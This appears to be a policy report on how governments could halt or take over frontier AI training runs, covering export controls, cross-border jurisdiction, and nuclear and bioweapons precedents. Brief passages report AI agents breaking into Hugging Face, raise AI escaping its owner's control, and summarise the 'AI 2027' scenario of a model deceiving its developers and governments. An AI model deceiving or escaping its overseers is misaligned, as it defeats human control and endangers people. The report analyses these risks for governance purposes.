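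A channel between the US and Chinese governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such a break-in was not deliberate. Early warning could also help the other country's companies block the agents.

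But the public announcements do not define "incident". The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term would cover a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. It might not cover a laboratory's AI rapidly improving its own successor.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on Chinese use of American chips, including in foreign data centres. Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two leaders promised more cooperation on AI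 but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

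Neither government had announced any use of the incident channel by late November. Even when it is working, it will only carry messages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same Straits Times preview of the talks, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Without inspections, American officials would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies to check a report that China had halted a dangerous run.

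## Projects that span borders or move their computing power

In the mid-2020s, Chinese developers that could not lawfully buy the best American AI chips rented them in Southeast Asia. A developer can be based in one country, run its project on chips in a second and sell the model in dozens more, and each of those countries has some claim to control the project.

Under international law, a state can often make laws about what its companies, citizens and products do abroad. But it cannot send officials to enforce those laws in another state without permission, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case in 1927. An American order about a data centre in Norway therefore works only if someone within reach of American officials obeys it, or if Norway enforces it.

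### Six grounds for control

The state where the data centre stands has the most direct power, because it governs its own territory. Its police can enter the building and its grid operator can cut the electricity, whoever owns the machines. These measures can stop everything on the site, but they don't affect parts of the project running elsewhere.

A state can also give orders to companies incorporated under its laws. An American developer would have to obey a valid stop order at its foreign sites too, and its engineers could end most computing jobs remotely. The order fails if a foreign subsidiary or landlord controls the machines and refuses to comply.

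The United States has its widest reach over projects abroad through the American technology used to make AI chips. Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, so ordinary export law would not cover a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia. The foreign direct product rule applies American export law to an item produced abroad if it was made directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment depends on such technology. In 2023 the Commerce Department extended the rule to advanced chips going anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence just as its parent does. Greenberg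 Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that Commerce confirmed this in May 2026. Commerce can use the rule to stop deliveries and resales, but not to shut down chips already installed.

A government can also regulate its citizens abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department forbade Americans anywhere to support certain Chinese chip factories, even if the goods fell outside export law, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022). A similar rule could force American researchers to leave a project in Abu Dhabi. But the Export Control Reform Act limits this power to activities connected with such things as nuclear weapons, missiles, or foreign military and intelligence services, so officials would have to link the training run to one of them.

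A state can close its market to an AI project that has customers there, as the European Union can under the AI Act, but this has no effect on a model without customers.

Most international payments in dollars pass through US banks, which must obey Treasury sanctions. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The usual legal basis for sanctions is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which requires a foreign interest, and a foreign data-centre operator would easily meet that requirement. Sanctions could stop a project from paying its rent or buying more chips, but not from using machines it had already paid for.

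### The November rule on rented chips

From 2023, suppliers needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and Chinese companies rented time on them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

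The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved against this on 16 November 2026 with an interim rule that took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies, or others from embargoed countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. National Law Review calculates that 758 Nvidia H100 chips would exceed the limit. On the same assumptions as for the Sanders bill, a cluster that small would need just over a year to reach 10^25 operations:

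758 × (4 × 10^14) = about 3 × 10^17 operations a second

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = about 33 million seconds

The limit is therefore far below frontier scale. Developers cannot easily avoid it by splitting a training run among small sites, because the count includes linked data centres. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers a middleman who rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. But the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese developer could still rent chips in Texas.

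The government relies on chip suppliers and data centres to identify who rents the chips. A supplier has to collect evidence of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not provide it, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. These checks could reveal ownership that customs records would miss, though a customer hiding behind an unknown shell company might still get through. Malaysia's trade minister has separately said that data centres there will have to disclose chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

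The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts renting them to a covered Chinese company needs American permission for the new use, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Sites that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. This makes the rule closer to a stop order than an ordinary export ban is, although 90 days would be a long time in an emergency.

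Its legal basis is uncertain, because it conflicts with BIS's old advice on cloud services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The government's best reply is that the rule controls chips, and that export law already treats a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. But according to Holland & Knight, BIS also claims that its 2023 rule always covered chips whose main remote user was a Chinese company, and tells anyone who read it differently to report their own violations. A court might find that claim hard to accept after years of contrary advice. The Act could settle the question. It has Senate sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had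 not passed it.

Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. Such disagreement could slow a decision in an emergency.

The November rule also formally removed model weights from the control list. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the old category covered unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including models that foreigners trained abroad on controlled chips. The government never enforced that control. If a dangerous model appeared in a foreign data centre now, officials would have to improvise, as they did in June.

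### Megaspeed and the limits of a blacklist

On 23 November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six other companies on its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything under American export control, and officials will normally refuse to grant one, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. The department cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

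The United States was late to blacklist Megaspeed, which its authorities had been investigating since 2024 and which Nvidia stopped selling to in June 2025. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to a Bloomberg estimate in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. At perhaps $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, that would buy about 115,000 chips. If they were all in one cluster, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 25 days. The listing makes spare parts harder to get but does not turn off the chips already imported.

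The listing of Megaspeed may not even stop new chip exports to the company. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House export control official, said the listing had "ZERO effect" because Commerce had not applied the foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed. He probably overstates the gap, since a separate rule of 16 November requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

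Cutting off payments would also have come too late. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex, one of the listed companies, had already paid about $4.2 billion to rent computing power from Megaspeed and others, according to a source cited in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

### The defence bill and chips that report their location

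Members of Congress wanted to add tougher chip controls to the annual defence bill and were still circulating drafts on 1 December, Lau and colleagues report. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or renting time on them from abroad. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill.

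The proposed Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. A trusted server could send a chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with a secret key and send it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 500 kilometres. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would rule out China but not Malaysia or Indonesia.

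A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a location check but cannot make it travel faster than light. To fake a nearby location, he would need to extract the chip's key or find a flaw in its software. He could also leave the chip offline, in which case officials would know that it was missing but not where it had gone.

Location checks would help against chip smuggling but not against developers renting chips abroad. A chip in Malaysia that serves a Chinese developer is where its paperwork says it is, and its location does not show whose model it is training. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

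A chip could also be designed to stop working unless it regularly received a new permit. That would let Washington halt a run abroad without the host country's help, but anyone who stole the signing keys could shut down other customers' data centres. Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches in 2025, after China's internet regulator questioned it about suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Foreign buyers would have the same worry about a disclosed switch.

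### Laws against obeying a foreign order

A host state can forbid companies to comply with another country's law. A 1996 EU regulation bars European companies from complying with a list of American sanctions laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran, and lets them sue to recover losses those laws cause. American export controls on AI are not on the list, but the Commission can add laws to it.

Courts can intervene too. In 1965 the US Treasury told the American company Fruehauf to make its French subsidiary cancel a sale of truck trailers bound for China. A French court put a temporary administrator in charge of the subsidiary to complete the sale. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies, including subsidiaries of American ones, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain forbade several companies to obey, France ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser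 to deliver, and Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

These cases involved goods that the host government wanted its companies to sell. A government would be less eager to defend a training run that might endanger its own people, but it might well defend one that promised a large economic or military advantage.

### One run in Texas, Abu Dhabi and Norway

Suppose an American developer uses 600 megawatts of computing in Texas, 200 in Abu Dhabi and 200 in northern Norway. The foreign sites are similar in size to announced projects. OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and others announced the Stargate UAE campus in May 2025, with a planned first stage of 200 megawatts. In July 2025, the companies Nscale and Aker announced a 230-megawatt site near Narvik in Norway, with a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026.

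The Texas machines update the model's weights. The foreign machines run copies of the model on practice tasks and send back the results. This work suits distant sites because it doesn't require them to exchange data constantly. Each site keeps a current copy of the weights. The developer owns the Texas site but rents the two foreign sites from local companies. The US government orders the developer to stop under a new licensing law, so the order is clearly valid in the United States.

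If the developer cooperates, its engineers can halt the project at all three sites that night and restrict access to the copies. The borders matter only if the developer stalls or somebody abroad wants to continue it.

In Texas, federal officials can get a court order, enter the site and end the run within hours or days. They can also prosecute executives who refuse to comply, but only one of the three copies is in Texas.

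Only the Emirati authorities can enter the Abu Dhabi site and switch it off. Washington can threaten its future chip supplies because, according to Holland & Knight, advanced chips going to the Emirates need a licence unless everyone involved in the transaction is pre-approved. It could also revoke the site operator's pre-approval, tell Nvidia to withdraw support, and try to bring American engineers home. None of this would immediately stop the machines.

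The Emirati government could refuse to admit American inspectors and order the operator to keep the site running. The government relies on American chips and military protection, so it would probably agree to a stop if it believed the danger was real. But it might also suspect that Washington only wanted to slow a rival, or decide that a copy of the world's best model was worth more than the next shipment of chips. The developer could reduce the risk of the government taking a copy by keeping the encryption keys for stored weights in the United States, but that would not protect weights in the memory of running machines.

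US officials have fewer formal powers over a project in Norway because advanced chips can normally be exported there without a licence, so there is usually no licence to revoke. Norwegian courts would not enforce an American regulator's order, and a Norwegian operator that cut off its customer just because US officials asked might breach its contract. Norway would normally extradite an employee only for conduct that was a crime in both countries.

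Norway could act under its Security Act, which lets the government make decisions needed to prevent a threat to national security. In 2021 it used the Act to block the sale of Bergen Engines to a Russian-controlled company. If the US government shared convincing evidence, Norwegian ministers could probably stop the run within a day or two. They might refuse if the evidence was secret, or if the Americans planned to restart the run in Texas later.

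### How long a move would take

With Texas off, the two foreign sites would have 40% of the original computing power, so work that would have taken another 30 days at full power would take at least 75 (30 ÷ 0.4). Engineers would first have to set up those sites to do the job Texas had been doing, which might take days or weeks. Nobody would need to move the weights, because copies are already there.

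Other ways to replace Texas would take longer. These are rough estimates:

| Move | Likely time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Rent a large cluster elsewhere | Weeks to months | Finding enough connected chips that are free |
| Ship the Texas machines abroad | Months | Export licences, power and cooling at the new site |
| Build a new site | One to three years, perhaps months in the best case | Electricity, chips and equipment |

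If the Texas site used as much power per chip as is planned at Narvik, it would hold roughly 260,000 chips. These would fill about 3,600 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, each weighing more than a tonne, and federal officials could stop the lorries carrying them. New chips would also be hard to get, because Washington could order Nvidia not to supply them. The developer's most encouraging precedent for powering a new site is xAI's cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, which the company said it built in 122 days in 2024. xAI used an existing factory building and brought in gas generators. A company hiding from its own government would struggle to match that speed.

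### Would strict powers drive projects abroad?

Critics argue that if one country can halt a training run, developers will train somewhere else. The Chinese companies that rented computing power in Southeast Asia are good evidence for this. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis says in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Controls have also moved American work abroad. In 1999 RSA opened an Australian subsidiary to develop strong encryption outside American export rules.

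RSA needed only a few programmers, however, while a frontier developer needs hundreds of megawatts of power, and chips that America controls. Moving its headquarters would not free it from the foreign direct product rule, and much of its staff and money would probably remain in the United States. Washington can also press the new host country. The Commerce Department has said it could impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA. But closing the rental loophole took three years, and a developer that expected a similar delay might still think a move worthwhile.

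Another answer is to limit how much computing power a company can place abroad. Under a programme in the abandoned 2025 chip rule, approved American companies would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). They could have put no more than 7% in any one other country, such as the United Arab Emirates. The developer in the example, with 20% of its computing in Abu Dhabi, would have exceeded that limit. Such a cap would slow relocation, but American companies would also lose sales and access to cheap power abroad.

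The relocation argument is therefore a fairly weak objection to stopping a run that has already started. It is stronger over five or ten years, as companies choose new sites and governments decide whose chips to buy. If Washington often cut off foreigners without explanation, as it did in June, wealthy countries would have more reason to pay for chips and data centres it could not control. Clear rules and quick review would weaken that incentive, as would a shared rule among the few countries that dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them, including the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

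## Whether a government takeover would halt a project or speed it up

A government worried that a developer might move abroad could take over the project, then either halt it or finish it. The US government has owned or paid for three dangerous research programmes that it had good reasons to stop. It expanded one, ended another and partly paused the third.

### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project began in 1942 because American leaders feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat left the project as a result, and he is the only scientist known to have done so on grounds of conscience. He later recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said months earlier that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Germany surrendered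 in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb in July. By then it had cost about $2 billion, and the war with Japan gave the government a new reason to finish.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the work to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. It made the government the only lawful owner of nuclear bomb material and of nearly every plant that could make it in quantity. Companies could run those plants as contractors, but they could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. The takeover closed the field to private projects while the government's own arsenal grew:

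| Year | US nuclear warheads |
|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1950 | 299 |
| 1960 | 18,638 |
| 1967 | 31,255 |

Growth was slow at first, partly because many scientists went home after the war. It sped up after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. That October the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later.

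### Biological weapons

The United States also began developing biological weapons during the Second World War. In May 1969 President Nixon ordered a review of the programme, and on 25 November he announced that the country would give up biological weapons and do only defensive research. The Army had destroyed its stocks by early 1973, and part of its main laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, became a cancer research centre.

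Nixon needed no new law or court order to halt the US biological weapons program, because the government owned the laboratories, the weapons and the factory that made them. But even an owner can struggle to enforce a halt. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin that they should have destroyed.

Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons programme without any way to check that the Soviet Union would do the same. The two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted this in 1992.

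### Risky virus research

On 17 October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a review process for such experiments.

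The government could stop this work only by withholding money. Laboratories with private or foreign funding could lawfully continue.

### What made the difference

| | Atomic bomb | Biological weapons | Virus research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Very high | Low for a country with nuclear weapons | Little |
| Rivals | Germany, then the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union | Mostly other scientists |
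| Checking that others had stopped | No agreement on inspections | None | None |
| Who gained from continuing | The armed forces, laboratories and contractors | A small part of the Army | Researchers with grants |

The clearest difference between Nixon's decision to stop and Truman's decision to go ahead is military value. Nixon's advisers considered biological weapons unpredictable and thought nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, so he hardly needed what he was giving up. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Verification alone does not explain the difference, because nobody could verify a rival's restraint in any of the three cases.

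Advanced AI looks more like the atomic bomb. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for future attacks. The reports appeared in early June, days before the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Mythos 5.

A government might also be more willing to stop an AI project than a nuclear weapons project, because an AI, unlike a warhead, could escape its owner's control and act on its own. A president who thought this was likely would have a selfish reason to halt the project, whatever its military value.

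### The argument that a takeover would allow a pause

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts or a joint venture that the leading companies "voluntarily" joined, and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

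His argument that such a project would be safer rests on four premises:

1. Only a government can protect the weights from Chinese spies, and without that protection a lead over China is worthless.
2. Private companies compete for customers and investors, so they would race through an intelligence explosion even if some of them wanted to slow down.
3. A single chain of command could order a delay that several rival companies could not agree on.
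4. Whoever was in command would be willing to "spend some of our lead" on safety.

The claim about security is plausible. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up a national project, says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories, though outsiders can't check that. But government projects leak too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet bomb of 1949 closely copied it.

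The claims about competition and command are also fairly strong. One person in charge of all the leading projects could stop them all at once. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that teams inside one project can also race each other, and that regulation could slow competing companies without merging them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking.

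The weakest premise is that the government would be willing to delay. Aschenbrenner describes an official who must decide whether to postpone a training run by three months when the safety evidence is ambiguous and China may have stolen the weights. He doesn't say what the official should do. Elsewhere in the chapter, he says the head of the project will have "to build AGI, and to build it fast". He wants the government to win a race and also to be able to slow down, which is possible only if its lead is large enough.

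### The argument that a takeover would speed things up

A government could speed up a project by giving it more money and chips. Money may matter less than it did in the 1940s, when no company would have paid for the bomb. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan Project, at its peak, cost 0.4% of US output, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. Investors had already committed roughly that much a year to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. The government could help more by pooling several companies' chips for one model. But Forethought notes that bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the merged project down, and some researchers would probably quit.

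Military demand could also keep a project going. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington towards taking control: a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major training run that regulators discover too late, heavy military reliance on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. A dangerous model or a training run discovered too late might justify a halt. If the armed forces relied heavily on AI, or China had made a breakthrough, the government would want faster progress.

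Secrecy would remove some of the people who might object. Hugging Face and outside testers helped reveal OpenAI's problems in 2026. Fewer outsiders would be able to examine a classified project, and an employee who went to the press could go to prison.

Finally, a takeover might provoke China. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) starts from the assumption behind most calls for a race, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, China would see an American government project as a threat to its survival. If China could steal the results, it would keep pace. If security was too good for that, it might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project finished, so better security could make a war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan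 more likely to become a war.

Forethought is less certain. A merged American project might gain a big enough lead to pause later without being overtaken. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to slow down at the crucial moment. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging is probably harmful, mainly because it would give a few people too much power.

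### Whether rivals would hold back

Katzke and Futerman think states could still avoid a race. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. The payoff table in their paper doesn't quite fit that description, because it has a state that holds back alone doing better than one that joins the race. Swapping the two uneven outcomes fixes this and gives these payoffs for one state:

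| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when:

10p > 2p + 1(1 − p)

p > 1/9, or about 11%

The numbers are only illustrative, but if mutual restraint is much better than a race, a state needs only modest confidence that its rival is holding back, so inspections would not have to be perfect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

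The outcome depends on whether leaders accept these payoffs. If a president believes that winning alone is worth 12, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how this could happen without an agreement. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build. Inspections that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision.

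Nixon's example suggests that a leader sometimes stops without any of this, but only when he has little fear of what the rival will do with the technology.

### The two endings of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, explores the same choice in fiction. An American company called OpenBrain is only a few months ahead of China when it finds evidence that its best model, which does most of the company's research, is deceiving it. After a leak to the press, the government and the company set up a joint committee to oversee the project.

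In one ending, the committee keeps using the model. Its successors deceive both governments and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the committee shuts down the suspect model and returns to an older, more trustworthy one, but the project still continues. The president uses the Defense Production Act to move computing power from other American companies to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain still builds superintelligence, and a small group ends up with enormous power.

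The scenario illustrates that having control of a project is different from deciding to stop it, though it is not evidence about what would happen. The committee has the same powers in both endings, but its decision depends on how seriously its members take the safety evidence.

### Which forms of takeover include a power to stop

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the US government would probably tighten its control of AI companies in steps rather than seize them. The essay lists 13 groups of measures, including inspections, board seats, limits on computing power, share purchases and a ban on large training runs. Convergence expected Washington to avoid slowing AI development unless there was an international agreement that included China.

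Two of its imagined scenarios show how the outcome depends on the government's motive. When China pulls ahead in autonomous weapons, the government puts its own people on company boards to make sure the laboratories speed up military work. When a biotech start-up's AI makes it easy to design deadly viruses, the government buys the company and bans such private research, but keeps the technology for itself.

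Only some forms of takeover would let officials end a training run, even if they wanted to:

| Form | American example | Power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | The Atomic Energy Commission's weapons plants | Yes, at once |
| Operational direction | The steel mills in 1952 | Yes, while the direction lasts |
| Majority stake | General Motors in 2009 | Yes, through the board |
| Golden share (a special share with a veto) | U.S. Steel in 2025 | Only if its terms mention training |
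| Minority stake | Intel in 2025 | No |
| Exclusive contract | Makers of military aircraft | Only by ending payment |

Full ownership and operational direction are the strongest forms of government control, though the 1952 steel seizure case, Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, suggests that a president would need a statute to impose either. A majority owner can replace directors who refuse to stop a project, but doing so may take days or weeks.

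A government can also use a golden share to keep a project running. President Trump's share in U.S. Steel lets him block some plant closures, and in September 2025 his administration reportedly used it to keep an Illinois plant processing steel. A similar share in an AI company might let him forbid it to pause. Ending an exclusive contract stops the government's payments but doesn't necessarily stop the work. When Trump ended federal use of Anthropic's products in February 2026, the company kept training models.

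A government doesn't always need to own a company to influence it. Nvidia's board removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in late 2026 and reinstated him less than two weeks later, allegedly after intense lobbying by the White House, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. The government held no shares in the company.

In a reply to readers of *Soft Nationalization*, one of its authors wrote that the government could control the uses of AI that matter to national security while owning little or none of the companies. A commenter thought that if officials became frightened enough of superintelligence, they would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles to full nationalisation and carry it out.

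### What American officials said and did in 2026

On 2 June, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, have votes and board seats, and pay dividends to Americans, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea "a beautiful thing". Earlier that day, David Sacks had warned that nationalising AI would speed up a merger of companies and government that was already under way.

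OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already pitched a government stake to officials. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports in July said that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks, according to the same article.

TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that Trump, in a later interview with TIME, flatly rejected nationalising the leading laboratories but said "I might" about buying stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Any purchase would probably resemble the August 2025 Intel deal, in which the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker and got no board seat. As of early December 2026, neither AI company had announced a deal.

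Congress has taken no step towards government ownership. The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and sees this as an early sign of contingency planning. The security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that failing AI companies should become national laboratories under democratic control. The R Street Institute, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, opposes both outright government ownership and equity stakes because it fears they would damage competition and innovation.

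A small stake could make the government less willing to stop a project. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) observes that it would give Washington a financial reason to help the companies grow. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn. Suppose the government owned 5% and a long halt halved the company's value:

5% × $1.4 trillion = $70 billion

half of $70 billion = $35 billion lost

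With a 50% stake, the loss would be $350 billion. Sanders's fund would have the votes to order a pause, but its dividends would give millions of Americans a reason to oppose one. If Congress also passed his superintelligence ban, the public would own a large part of companies whose training the government had paused.

Minority stakes like the one Trump took in Intel would give the government a financial incentive to keep an AI project going, but not the votes to control it. Trump has said that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, so a takeover by his administration would probably keep a leading project running, perhaps with better security and more chips. A later president who wanted to stop the project would need more control than the Intel deal gives.

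## How emergency powers are misused and what limits them

Any power strong enough to halt or take over a leading AI project would also be useful to an official with other aims. Officials have misused emergency powers to punish companies they dislike, gain leverage on unrelated issues, and keep special authority or seized property after a crisis has passed.

### Punishing a disfavoured company

An official uses a power on a pretext when the reason they give isn't the real one. Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon did this when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

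In a similar case, the Interior Department halted work on five offshore wind farms in December 2025, citing national security. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) points out that the administration's stated policy was to "kill the wind industry in America", even though the president had declared a national emergency over an energy shortage. Courts issued five injunctions, and work resumed within about six weeks. The security concern may have been partly genuine, since turbines can interfere with radar.

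Triggers as broad as those in the AI Kill Switch Act would make pretexts easy to find. When officials keep their reasons secret, as they did in June, outsiders cannot tell a pretext from a real concern.

### Leverage for an unrelated aim

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, amid reports about his private life and a foreign intelligence effort aimed at him. The board said it did not plan to bring him back, then reinstated him on 23 November. Three people told the Washington Post that, between those dates, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, discussed using the Defense Production Act to press for his return, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. The Act doesn't let officials choose a company's chief executive, but one of the three said officials could have used it to make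 Nvidia shift more production to military projects, which would have cut its profits.

The Pentagon denies this. An unnamed official said the conversations "never happened", according to Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law*. It is unclear whether the idea reached Trump or Nvidia. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors did not feel threatened.

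Even if the report is right, the Act may not have been the government's strongest means of pressure. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute thought the law did not support tying up Nvidia in government contracts and that export controls would have worked better, according to Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*. A company that depends on export licences, as Nvidia does, may comply without an explicit threat, which leaves a court with no order to review.

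### Emergencies that never end

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list kept by a legal policy institute, has 91 entries up to June 2026. Presidents had renewed 44 of these emergencies in the previous 12 months. Twenty-four of those were more than ten years old, and the oldest dated from 1979.

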